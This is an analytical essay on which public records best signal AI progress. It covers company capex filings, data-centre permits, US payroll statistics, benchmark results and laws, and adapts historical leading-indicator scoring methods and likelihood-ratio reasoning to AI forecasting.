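# Choosing Public Data Sources as Evidence of AI Progress: Compute Filings, Labour Statistics, Benchmarks and Statutes

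## What counts as a signal of AI progress

Public data sources on artificial intelligence (AI) are records that anyone can look up and check. They include the accounts that technology companies file with regulators, the permits and power requests behind data centres, government surveys of jobs, test results that outsiders can repeat, and laws. Forecasters use them because company announcements come from people with something to sell, and experts disagree. A record is useful to a forecaster when it is a signal, meaning that what it shows is more likely if one forecast is right than if a rival forecast is right. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the signal's strength.

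In September 2026, public sources appeared to contradict one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its new model, claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve in full. For the same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that payrolls had grown by 29,000, unemployment was 4.2%, and employment had changed little in every major industry. Hiring was slow, but CBS News, in *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts* (2026), attributed this to energy prices and inflation.

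Timing explains part of the gap. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the payroll survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. OpenAI had begun to release Astra only in the first days of September. But earlier models had been on sale for years, so timing cannot explain all of the gap. Most of it exists because test scores and payroll counts measure different things. ARC Prize itself warned that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

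### Three forecast targets

"AI progress" can mean at least three things that a forecaster might want to predict. Capability is what AI systems can do under stated conditions. Use is how widely and heavily people and firms employ them. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, productivity, wages or jobs. The same source can be strong evidence about one of these and almost no evidence about another.

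A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, bears most directly on capability. It is much weaker evidence of use, even when the tasks come from paid work. GDPval's tasks, for example, are modelled on a wide range of digital jobs, and each task takes a professional about a day. *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, finds that GDPval's realism is limited because the instructions contain everything the model needs and there is no messy working environment to navigate.

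Cost can also keep a technically feasible system from being deployed. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, separates technical feasibility from cost-effective deployment. A firm pays once to integrate a system into its software and procedures, then pays each time the system runs. Outsiders can observe some of the running cost but almost none of the integration cost, which may be the larger obstacle. A 10% gain on one task also need not produce a 10% gain for the firm, since the delay may be at another step.

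Labour statistics are among the best public evidence of AI's economic effect, but they are poor evidence of its capability. Payroll totals could stay flat because AI systems are weak, because few firms have deployed strong systems, or because firms use strong systems to help staff instead of replacing them. Factors other than AI also affect payrolls. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) that, because of retirements and tighter immigration, the US economy now needs far fewer new jobs to hold unemployment steady, and some economists put the number close to zero.

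AI also creates jobs before it can remove any. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked part of the year's recovery in construction and factory hiring to data centres. Construction firms had added 95,000 jobs by October 2026 and factories 101,000, after cuts in both industries the year before. A payroll total therefore combines hiring from AI spending with any job losses from AI use. These can offset each other, so a forecaster who looks only at the total may see no change even when both are large.

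AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or assist. Sorting jobs by exposure can suggest where AI's effect on employment might show first, but not whether jobs will be gained or lost. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who counts as exposed because AI tools can assist her research, yet who may end up with more billable hours. Soto and colleagues class information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed. In the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' initial figures, the information industry lost about 120,000 jobs and financial activities lost about 107,000, while professional and business services gained about 123,000.

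Of the three targets, use has the least public data. Company spending and benchmark scores do not show how many people use AI. The closest official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. Soto and colleagues regard it as an early and representative signal of deployment, but caution that it does not distinguish a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its billing around AI, since both answer yes.

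### From spending to economic effect

The three targets belong to one causal chain. Companies spend money on data centres and chips, which supply compute. Developers use the compute, along with data and better methods, to train and run more capable systems. If the systems are worth their price, firms adopt them, and if firms adopt them widely enough, output and employment change.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. US companies report it every quarter in a filing called a 10-Q, and Soto and colleagues measure it by the line for purchases of property and equipment. That line includes spending unrelated to AI, which inflates the figure. It also omits much of the capacity that companies lease, so it increasingly understates the total as leasing grows.

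Compute is the calculation available for training or running AI systems. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Analysts often express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts one campus in Texas at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations per second at the chips' highest 8-bit rating. A day at that rate would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A site's size does not reveal the size of any training run there, because real workloads run well below the rating and the figure covers all uses of the chips, including answering customers' questions.

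The starting point of the chain is open to dispute. Soto and colleagues place capability and falling costs first, then investment and adoption, then productivity and jobs, because economists usually describe general-purpose technologies such as electricity in that order. Starting from spending is just as defensible, because the chain loops back on itself. Companies see what this year's systems can do and pay for the data centres that will train later ones. A rise in capex therefore supplies an input to future capability and also shows that some well-informed companies expect a return, but it cannot show whether that return exists.

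Whether a data series is a leading indicator depends on what it is compared with. The monthly Census figure for data-centre construction leads demand for computing equipment, because builders put up the shell before anyone installs servers. The same figure coincides with construction employment, because builders are employed while the work is under way. It lags the decision to invest, which the company made months or years earlier. Similarly, a benchmark score moves with capability, lags the compute that made it possible, and may lead productivity by a long and unknown interval. Soto and colleagues note that measured productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment.

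Laws can affect different stages of the chain. A city can encourage spending with a tax discount, and a state can hold back compute by refusing an air permit. A legislature can require tests of new models, which concerns capability, or restrict what employers do with them, which concerns use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio. The ban is good evidence of local opposition and limits what anyone can build there, but a forecaster can't use it to judge how capable the next model will be.

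| Kind of source | Place on the chain | What it may lead | Poor evidence on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and energy filings | Spending and compute | Capability, later use | Jobs that AI use removes or adds |
| Reproducible benchmark results | Capability | Use and economic effect, after an uncertain delay | How many firms use AI |
| Government labour statistics | Economic effect | Legal and political response | What AI systems can do |
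| Enacted statutes | Several links | Company conduct, once duties apply | Capability |

A weak reading late in the chain does not refute a strong one early in it, because each link takes time and can fail. It does count against a forecast of quick effects. Taking the indicators together, Soto and colleagues judged in July 2026 that the US economy was in a "buildout phase", with investment booming and no broad displacement of workers. They would treat a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI as one sign that this had changed. However, such industries may differ for reasons that predate AI.

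### Records, announcements, estimates and opinions

A source also has to be the kind of evidence it appears to be. A record is what someone has filed, surveyed, tested or enacted under a known procedure. An announcement is an interested party's statement about its plans or achievements. An estimate is a figure that an analyst derives from other evidence, and an opinion is a judgement about what the evidence means. Newspapers and forecasts often mix the four. The campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example of the differences because all four exist for the same buildings.

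heise online's *AI monster project Stargate is already under construction* describes President Trump presenting a $500 billion plan for AI data centres in January 2025, led by SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. At the same event, according to ENR's *AI Infrastructure*, Oracle's Larry Ellison named Abilene as the first site and said that the developer Crusoe was already at work there. Satellite images confirm this, and Epoch AI used them to date the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement. The announcement therefore came after work on the first buildings had begun, but before any visible work on most of the $500 billion plan.

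City documents contained firmer commitments. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Abilene had granted an 85% discount on property taxes for two decades and that the city's agreements required construction to be completed by August 2026. A signed obligation with a date is better evidence than a speech, but it does not show that the building has been completed. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation likewise gave only an expected completion date, 24 December 2025, for the halls of the second building. Epoch AI accepted that date because images showed the building looking unfinished in late September and finished by mid-January. The match was worse for the fourth building. A filing had it due by late March 2026, when it looked complete from outside but, judging partly by the number of parked cars, was not yet fully running.

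Estimates fill the gaps between such documents, but they get revised. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the operating capacity at Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts (GW), because it believed four of the eight buildings were running. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts (MW) were operational. By the next day, Epoch AI had cut its estimate to 0.3 GW. Oracle's figure appears to count only power for the computing equipment, while Epoch AI's includes cooling and lighting, so 200 MW and 0.3 GW can describe the same two buildings. An error of a factor of two is understandable in this kind of work, and Epoch AI corrected it within a week, but a forecaster who had copied the first figure into a model and never checked it again would have kept the error.

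In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had gone to the customer. Epoch AI reasonably assumed this meant that the chips were installed and ready. Its total of 824 MW for 1 November is less certain. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 in March looked about the same as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had begun operating seven months after that. This would mean Building 3 began operating in April, but the site's own timeline gives 23 May. With the May date, the same method points to mid-November. The difference is small, but it shows that a figure given to three digits can still depend heavily on judgement.

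Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the completed Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion in the original plan, though six other Stargate sites were under development by April 2026. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. Microsoft joined Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site instead. A forecast of OpenAI's compute at Abilene should therefore exclude the expansion, but a forecast of all compute in the United States should probably still include most of it, attributed to another company.

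Explaining economic statistics involves opinion. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a scholar's view that the gains from AI had started to arrive in 2025. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Nightly, called the evidence for large AI gains thin in the same year, when the US economy grew by 2.2% and employment by only 0.1%. The dispute is about why output grew faster than employment, and official statistics measure both but not the cause. Employment forecasts often have the same weakness. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited in the Los Angeles Times, expected job growth to slow in early 2027 because of higher interest rates and greater use of AI. If it does slow, the payroll total alone will not show how much each contributed.

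The most common problem with records is that they change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the payroll gain for September 2026 at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000. It later cut the figure to 3,000, as International Business Times reported in *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Records still have an advantage over announcements, because the agency publishes its method, explains each revision and keeps the earlier figures on file. Forecasters can therefore check what anyone could have known on a given day, as long as they note which vintage, or dated version of the series, they used.

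## Tests a data source must pass

Economists had to choose among public records long before AI forecasting began. In the 1930s, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research organisation, looked for economic series that could signal a coming recession or recovery. The US index of leading indicators grew out of their 1938 list.

The report that came with the list gave five properties of an ideal indicator, which Moore (1950) repeats in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators*. The series would cover at least half a century, to show how it behaved under many conditions. It would always turn before the economy did by the same interval, preferably six months. It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction meant something. Its swings would be large enough to recognise and would give some idea of the size of the change to come. It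 would also be connected closely enough with general business to justify some confidence that it would keep behaving as it had.

No series had all five properties, so Mitchell and Burns kept those that had consistently led, coincided with or lagged recoveries, meaning that the same timing held in at least two thirds of the recoveries a series covered. With a few exceptions, this rule left 71 series, and a stricter comparison cut them to 21.

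### Six scored criteria

Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, applied these ideas by giving each of 122 series up to 100 points on each of six criteria, then taking a weighted average. One of the higher-scoring series was manufacturers' new orders for durable goods, such as machinery and cars.

| Criterion | Question | Weight | Durable-goods orders |
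|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | Does the series represent an activity with a key role in business cycles? | 20% | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | Does it measure that activity by a sound and stable method? | 20% | 72 |
| Conformity | Has it risen in past expansions and fallen in past recessions? | 20% | 88 |
| Timing | Has it led, coincided or lagged consistently at past turning points? | 20% | 84 |
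| Smoothness | Does a change of direction usually last? | 10% | 60 |
| Currency | How soon do the figures appear? | 10% | 80 |
| Weighted average | | | 78 |

Moore and Shiskin gave only two scores for economic significance, 75 for a series with broad coverage and 50 for a narrow one, after trying finer distinctions and giving up. Breadth matters because a broad series can stay informative when its components change. If department stores decline, total retail sales will probably remain informative, but department-store sales may not. Similarly, the hyperscalers' combined capex should remain a useful indicator for longer than any single company's.

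Statistical adequacy can be scored with a checklist. Durable-goods orders earned 20 points because manufacturers reported them directly, 15 for a probability sample, 10 for covering the whole month and 5 for a published description of the method. The length and consistency of the series added 22. They earned nothing for revisions or sampling error, because the agency had not published a measure of either. An estimate of a data centre's capacity from satellite images would not earn the 20 points for direct reporting, but neither would the US index of industrial production, which relied largely on indirect sources.

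Conformity and timing are both judged on a series' past record. Orders had risen in all nine expansions on record and fallen in all nine recessions, but their conformity score was reduced for an extra downturn in 1951 that no recession matched. A series counts as leading if its median lead at past turning points is at least two months and it has led too often for chance to be a likely explanation. The test for chance comes from Moore's earlier work and assumes that an arbitrary series has a 43% chance of leading at any given turn. On that assumption, luck would produce at least four leads in six turns about 22% of the time, but at least 14 leads in 21 turns, the same proportion, only 2.5% of the time.

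Moore and Shiskin also tested the scoring system on an artificial series built from random numbers. They lined the series up with the business cycle from four different starting dates. It scored 0 for conformity all four times and 0 for timing three times. The scores therefore separate real indicators from noise, at least when there are decades of cycles to compare them with.

### Revisions and real-time tests

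An early figure is useful only if later corrections don't overwhelm it. Moore and Shiskin suggested comparing the average revision to a series' monthly change, R, with the average monthly change in its underlying trend, C, ignoring plus and minus signs in both. Early figures are acceptable if

R / C < 1.

Suppose a jobs series is typically revised by 40,000 while its trend moves by 50,000 a month. The ratio of revisions to trend is 0.8, so the series passes. If the trend slows to 20,000 a month while revisions stay the same size, the ratio rises to 2 and the series fails, even though the agency is working as carefully as before. US payrolls in 2026 were close to this second case, as the repeated revisions to September's small gain showed.

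The 1967 scoring system treated revisions as a small part of statistical adequacy, but later versions gave them a separate mark. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, lists marks for the leading index itself for 1947 to 1980. It got 100 for smoothness but 0 for revisions. Some of the index's components arrived too late for the first release, so the figure often changed a good deal a month later.

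Revisions also distort tests of whether an indicator worked. Robertson and Tallman (1998) compared two vintages of US industrial production, from January and December 1997. For mid-1995, the earlier vintage showed growth more than 2 percent lower than the later one. A researcher who tests a forecasting method on the later vintage gives it information that no forecaster had at the time. A real-time test avoids this by making the forecast for each past month using only the data as they stood in that month.

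Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index*, assembled the data for such a test, with every estimate of the US leading index since its launch in 1968, more than 70,000 entries. They pointed out that, besides the problem of late data, the index's compilers had changed its weights and swapped its components after the fact to improve its performance as a leading indicator. The revised index could therefore appear to predict recessions well partly because its compilers already knew when they had occurred.

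In a companion article the same year, the two economists tested whether the index helped to predict industrial production. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) report in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* that the index helped substantially with revised data, but that the benefit disappeared with the data available at the time, and a simple projection from past production often did better.

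Later studies dispute how general this failure is. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, used 407 monthly vintages to predict growth in a broader index of current activity. Averaged over 36 forecasting models, the revised leading index reduced the mean squared error by 34%, but the index as published reduced it by only 8%. They also found that compilers had changed components mostly because better data became available or old data got worse, though they could not rule out some fitting to the past. Heij and colleagues, using vintages from 1989 to 2009, found that the index improved real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10 to 15% but did not help forecast the broader index, which is nearly the reverse of both earlier results. They suggested that related work by McGuckin's group had looked better because most of its models used figures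 that were not yet available at the time of the forecast.

These studies agree that indicators look better when tested on revised data, but disagree about how useful they are when tested on the data available at the time. Their usefulness seems to depend on the period and on what is being forecast. McGuckin and Ozyildirim's results also show that a good list of indicators can become less useful over time. In real-time tests ending in 1996, the list chosen in 1989 and the list chosen in 1996 did about equally well. When the tests continued to 2002, the 1989 list made the forecast worse in 18 of the 36 models, and the 1996 list did so in only 6.

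Dated copies of AI data are worth saving because published estimates can change. Anyone who later tests whether data-centre capacity predicted AI capability will have to base a forecast dated 17 April 2026 on the figures available that day. For Abilene, that means Epoch AI's first estimate, even though Epoch AI halved it within a week.

### What does not carry over to AI

The business-cycle system relies on repetition. The United States had been through many recessions by 1967, so Moore and Shiskin could count how often each series had moved in the expected direction. The change that AI forecasters want to predict has no earlier instances, so conformity and timing, which together carry 40% of the weight, cannot be scored.

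A little more history would not solve this. Moore's conformity test assumes that an unrelated series has an even chance of moving the right way in any one phase. One completed AI transition would provide only one phase, so a worthless indicator would have a 50% chance of a perfect record. In *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting*, Klein and Moore (1982) could test their indicators on data they had not used to choose them, from the United States and nine other countries. AI forecasters can partly imitate this by comparing countries or industries that adopt AI at different times. But these use much the same models and face the same economic shocks, so ten of them would provide less evidence than ten separate transitions.

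The forecaster has to state a mechanism in place of the missing record. For each series, the forecaster should write down what must happen between the series and the forecast target, roughly how long that takes, and what observation would show that the connection had broken. For capex and capability, the mechanism is that companies buy chips, install them and train larger models on them. The connection would break if the chips sat idle for lack of power, or if companies used nearly all of them to serve existing customers.

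Moore and Shiskin would not have accepted this as a full substitute. They called economic significance indispensable, but doubted that an indicator with a theoretical role and no supporting record deserved a high mark. Their own field had the opposite weakness. Critics called the leading index "measurement without theory", a phrase Auerbach examines in *The Index of Leading Indicators*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had faulted Burns and Mitchell in 1947 for lacking a formal statistical framework, according to *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*. AI forecasters have plausible theories but almost no record, so even their best indicators deserve less confidence than durable-goods orders did after eighteen consistent phases.

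Lead time also matters, because a very long lead makes it hard to tell which event an indicator was leading. Moore and Shiskin saw this problem in the growth of the money supply. They matched its low point in December 1959 with the end of a recession in February 1961, but that recession did not begin until May 1960. The same problem will arise if productivity jumps in 2030, since people could credit the capex of 2024, 2026 or both.

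Statistical adequacy, smoothness and currency do apply to evidence of AI progress. Averaging several months of data makes a series smoother but less current. Moore and Shiskin cite a study of 150 economic series, in which the underlying cycle outweighed the noise, on average, from one month to the next in only about a quarter of the series. They thought a series that appeared five or six months late would be of little use for tracking recessions, and currency matters even more for AI. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* described the leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath. Five months later, OpenAI claimed 98% on that benchmark's Tier 4.

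### Four more tests for AI data

Moore and Shiskin worked mostly with government statistics and industry surveys, whose respondents had little reason to mislead about the business cycle. Much of the data on AI comes from companies that use it to raise money, recruit staff and sell products. Four more tests address this difference in incentives.

**A penalty for false reporting.** Zarnowitz mentions concealment and falsification among the possible causes of error in economic data, but the scoring system gave no marks for deterring them. A forecaster should ask what penalty the source would face if the figure were false. A material misstatement in a quarterly report can bring legal action from regulators and shareholders, while an exaggerated benchmark score may bring only criticism. The penalty matters most where the motive to mislead is strong, so its absence is less worrying in an anonymous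 survey than in a product launch.

**Independence of the measurer.** The organisation that produces a number should not gain from a particular result. This is hard to arrange for the most important AI data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so only they hold much of the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research. Some companies publish indicators voluntarily, but the coverage is incomplete and uneven. The paper recommends standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, and public funding for third-party measurement.

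**Reproducibility.** Another competent person should be able to repeat the measurement and get about the same answer. Moore and Shiskin gave only 5 points for a full description of methods, which was reasonable when a statistical agency was responsible for the series. The description should count for more with an AI test, because small choices of method can change the result greatly, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games. Nobody can rerun a monthly jobs survey, so for official statistics the nearest equivalent is a published method and an archive of past vintages.

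**Resistance to being targeted.** A number that people try to raise for its own sake can lose its meaning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that Marilyn Strathern later generalised it to say that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

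A benchmark can track mathematical ability well until developers train on similar problems or publish only their best results. The score then rises faster than the ability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this to coaching in human exams, where pupils learn the format of the test as well as the subject. A high score on a fixed set of problems shows only that a system does well on problems of that kind.

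Pushing a measure further can do nothing for the real goal, or it can harm it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of the law, and proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are rare, the highest scores still mostly belong to the best systems. If they are fairly common, the very highest scores tend to reflect a large gap rather than success at the goal, and selecting for the score can select against the goal. A forecaster should therefore be most suspicious of a record score on a test that offers a shortcut worth a great many points.

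Other sources face this pressure to different degrees. Labour totals resist it well because no company can move national payrolls far enough to matter. Capex is in between, since a company can report less of it by leasing a data centre instead of building one. Governments can also create the pressure by attaching rules to an indicator. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises using indicators to structure a continuing assessment, not as trip wires for an automatic response. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which heavy use of a metric can make it useless or harmful, so a single safeguard is unlikely to be enough.

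Passing one of the four tests can partly make up for failing another. A company's claim about its own model is not independent, and the company faces little legal risk if the claim is false, but these weaknesses matter much less if outsiders can rerun the evaluation. An employment survey is not reproducible, but the people who run it have no stake in the result and few people could manipulate it.

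### A pledge and a filing

Suppose a company announces in a press release that it will invest $100 billion in AI data centres, and also reports its capex every quarter. The illustrative marks below leave out conformity and timing for lack of past cycles, and smoothness because a single pledge has no monthly movement. They replace economic significance with a stated mechanism.

| Test | Pledge | Filed capex | Reason for the difference |
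|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | 50 | 50 | None: both concern one company's spending on compute, a narrow series |
| Statistical adequacy | 10 | 70 | A pledge may have no fixed period or definition; the filing has both, but mixes in spending unrelated to AI |
| Currency | 100 | 60 | The pledge is public at once; the filing follows the end of the quarter by weeks |
| Penalty for false reporting | 20 | 90 | Plans can change without anyone having lied; a false account of past spending is a legal matter |
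| Independence | 0 | 50 | Outside accountants check the company's figures, but no one checks the pledge |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 50 | Outsiders can compare the filing with the rest of the accounts, but cannot recount the purchases |
| Resistance to targeting | 10 | 60 | A pledge exists partly for publicity; leasing can shift spending out of the filed line |
| Simple average | 29 | 61 | |

The pledge's one advantage is that it can come years before the spending, so a forecaster can use it to work out which filings, permits and power requests to look for. But it may be impossible to match with any single filing. The Stargate plan, for example, involved several companies, so no one company's accounts could confirm it.

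Someone else could reasonably give different marks or weights, as Moore and Shiskin conceded about their own system, though they guessed that other people's marks would correlate fairly well with theirs. They wrote that the system was certain to contain an arbitrary element, and that explicit scoring might only move the analyst's judgement to an earlier stage, where its consequences are harder to see. But they argued that scoring still forces analysts to state what they think of each property of a series, so that others can review and improve the work. They also did not simply pick the series with the highest totals.

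Auerbach's work on a related point gives this reply some support. The leading index used a method for weighting its twelve components, and he found the result indistinguishable from an index with equal weights. His finding concerns weights on series rather than criteria, so it does not settle the matter for a scoring table. Readers can check a table directly by changing its weights. In the table above, the filing scores at least as high as the pledge on every test except currency. If the other tests share the remaining weight equally, the pledge comes out ahead only when currency has more than about 53% of the total weight. The order of the two sources is therefore fairly safe, but the exact totals of 29 and 61 mean little.

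### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A source that scores 61 is better than one that scores 29, but a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio to work out how far to move her forecast. In an example with invented numbers, AI progress over the next few years will be either fast or slow, and the forecaster starts with a 30% probability of fast progress. She decides in advance what would count as a large rise in capex, and thinks such a rise has a probability of 0.8 if progress will be fast and 0.5 if it will be slow. The second number is high because companies also spend heavily when they expect fast progress and turn out to be wrong.

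A filing then shows the rise. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of fast progress divided by the probability of slow progress:

- Starting odds: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- Likelihood ratio: 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6
- New odds: 0.43 × 1.6 = 0.69
- New probability: 0.69 / (1 + 0.69) = 0.41

A record spending figure raises the forecast probability of fast progress only from 30% to about 41%, because the same figure would be quite likely even if progress were slow.

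Suppose she sees flat employment instead. She gives this a probability of 0.7 under fast progress and 0.95 under slow progress, since even very capable systems might take years to affect total employment. The ratio is about 0.74, which lowers the same 30% to about 24%. If she saw both signals, multiplying the two ratios would give about 34%, but this is valid only if the signals are independent given the speed of progress. AI indicators often overlap. For example, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) dropped a measure of countries' AI computing power because it ranked them in exactly the same order as their total training compute did.

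The probabilities in such an example are judgements that no scoring table can supply, but forecasters can grade the results. Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, used the leading index to update the probability of a turning point step by step, then applied formal scoring rules to those probabilities. AI forecasters can do the same with questions that resolve within a year or so, long before anyone knows how the whole transition turned out.

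The invented numbers also illustrate how much a penalty for false reporting adds to a source's value as evidence. Suppose that every company whose capex will rise pledges a rise, and that half of the companies whose capex will not rise pledge one too. The probability of a pledge is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 under fast progress and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under slow progress. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, compared with 1.6 for a filing, so a pledge lifts the forecast from 30% to only 34%. When the filing comes out, its effect should replace the pledge's, because counting both would count the same spending twice. The forecast becomes 41% if the filing shows a rise and about 15% if it doesn't.

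## Company filings on capital spending

A company's filings contain several figures that could count as capital spending (capex), and for one quarter these can differ by more than ten billion dollars, though newspapers usually report a single number. Companies listed in the United States file a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and a 10-K after the full year. Anyone can read both in EDGAR, the online database of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

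### Reading a filing in order

The line for purchases of property and equipment in the cash flow statement shows the cash a company paid during the period for land, buildings, servers and chips. Purchases appear in this line when the company pays for them, so chips received in September and paid for in October appear a quarter late.

A company can also lease a data centre instead of buying one. A finance lease resembles buying on credit. When the lease begins, the company records the building as an asset and the future rent as a debt, but it pays little cash, so the lease's value doesn't appear in the purchases line. It appears in a separate disclosure of new leased assets, and the company repays the debt over the following years. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Epoch AI excludes operating leases from its capex series because few analysts include them and the data are less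 detailed, and it acknowledges that this understates total investment.

Companies disclose signed leases that have not begun, and contracts for future purchases, only in the notes to their accounts. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, gives both. At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun, for data centres and network infrastructure. It also had $237.67 billion of contracts it could not cancel, of which $42.25 billion was due in the rest of 2026, $47.65 billion in 2027, and more than 60% after 2027. The contracts also cover consumer hardware, so the total does not measure orders for AI chips alone.

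Annual reports also give asset lives, the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its equipment. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, puts the useful life of the main technology in a data centre at four to six years. A company that spends $60 billion on servers would report a yearly cost of $15 billion over four years, or $10 billion over six. The choice changes its profit but not the cash it paid or the number of chips it owns. Asset lives matter more to a forecast of total compute, because a company with flat capital spending will eventually spend most of its server budget on replacements.

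| Item | Where to find it | What it records | Likely lead over working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases | Cash flow statement | Payments during the period | Months for servers, longer for buildings |
| New finance leases | Supplementary cash flow data or lease note | Sites the company has just taken over | The time needed to install equipment |
| Operating leases | Balance sheet and lease note | Rented sites already under the company's control | Little, once the equipment is in |
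| Leases not yet begun | Notes | Rent promised on future sites | Often two to three years, sometimes more |
| Purchase commitments | Notes | Contracts for equipment, cloud capacity and other goods | Months to many years |
| Asset lives | Accounting policies in the 10-K | How long the company expects equipment to last | None; useful for estimating retirements |

### One quarter, three totals

Companies define capex differently when they talk to investors. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases, but not the value of new ones. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases.

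A company's reported capital spending can vary widely with the definition used. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft told investors that its capex was $34.9 billion, including $11.1 billion of finance leases, and that it had paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment.

| Definition | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases, as at Alphabet and Oracle | 19.4 | $19.4 billion |
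| Cash purchases plus new finance leases, as in Epoch AI's series | 19.4 + 11.1 | $30.5 billion |
| Microsoft's own, which adds unpaid equipment | 19.4 + 11.1 + 4.4 | $34.9 billion |

Based on Microsoft's definition, the remaining $4.4 billion appears to be mostly equipment it has not yet paid for. Microsoft's total is 80% higher than the cash figure. The cash figure is better for judging whether Microsoft can afford its spending, and the wider figures for how much capacity it is adding. Comparing Microsoft's own figure with Alphabet's exaggerates Microsoft's share of the buildout.

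Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating capex from XBRL tags, the machine-readable labels that companies attach to figures in their filings. It uses the tag PaymentsToAcquirePropertyPlantAndEquipment for Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and PaymentsToAcquireProductiveAssets for Amazon. It then adds new finance leases. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet tag these directly, although Alphabet only began in 2024. Epoch AI infers Meta's from changes in its total leased assets, and Oracle's from its leased assets and their amortisation (the yearly reduction in their recorded value). It warns that these approximations may miss some new leases.

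The reporting periods also need adjusting. Some filings give only a running total for the year, so quarterly spending has to be calculated by subtraction. If a company reports $22 billion for the first three months and $50 billion for the first six, it spent $28 billion in the second quarter. Fourth-quarter spending is the annual total minus the other three quarters. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

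Epoch AI then fits an exponential trend to the five companies' combined spending. From the second quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025, capex grew by 72% a year (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%), a rate at which it doubles about every 15 months. The interval is narrow because spending stayed close to the trend, but it does not account for errors in the inferred leases or the chance that the trend will change.

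Later filings show no slowdown up to September 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, up 84% on a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gave $207 billion, up about 83% from $113 billion the year before. Both figures leave out Oracle, so neither exactly continues Epoch AI's series.

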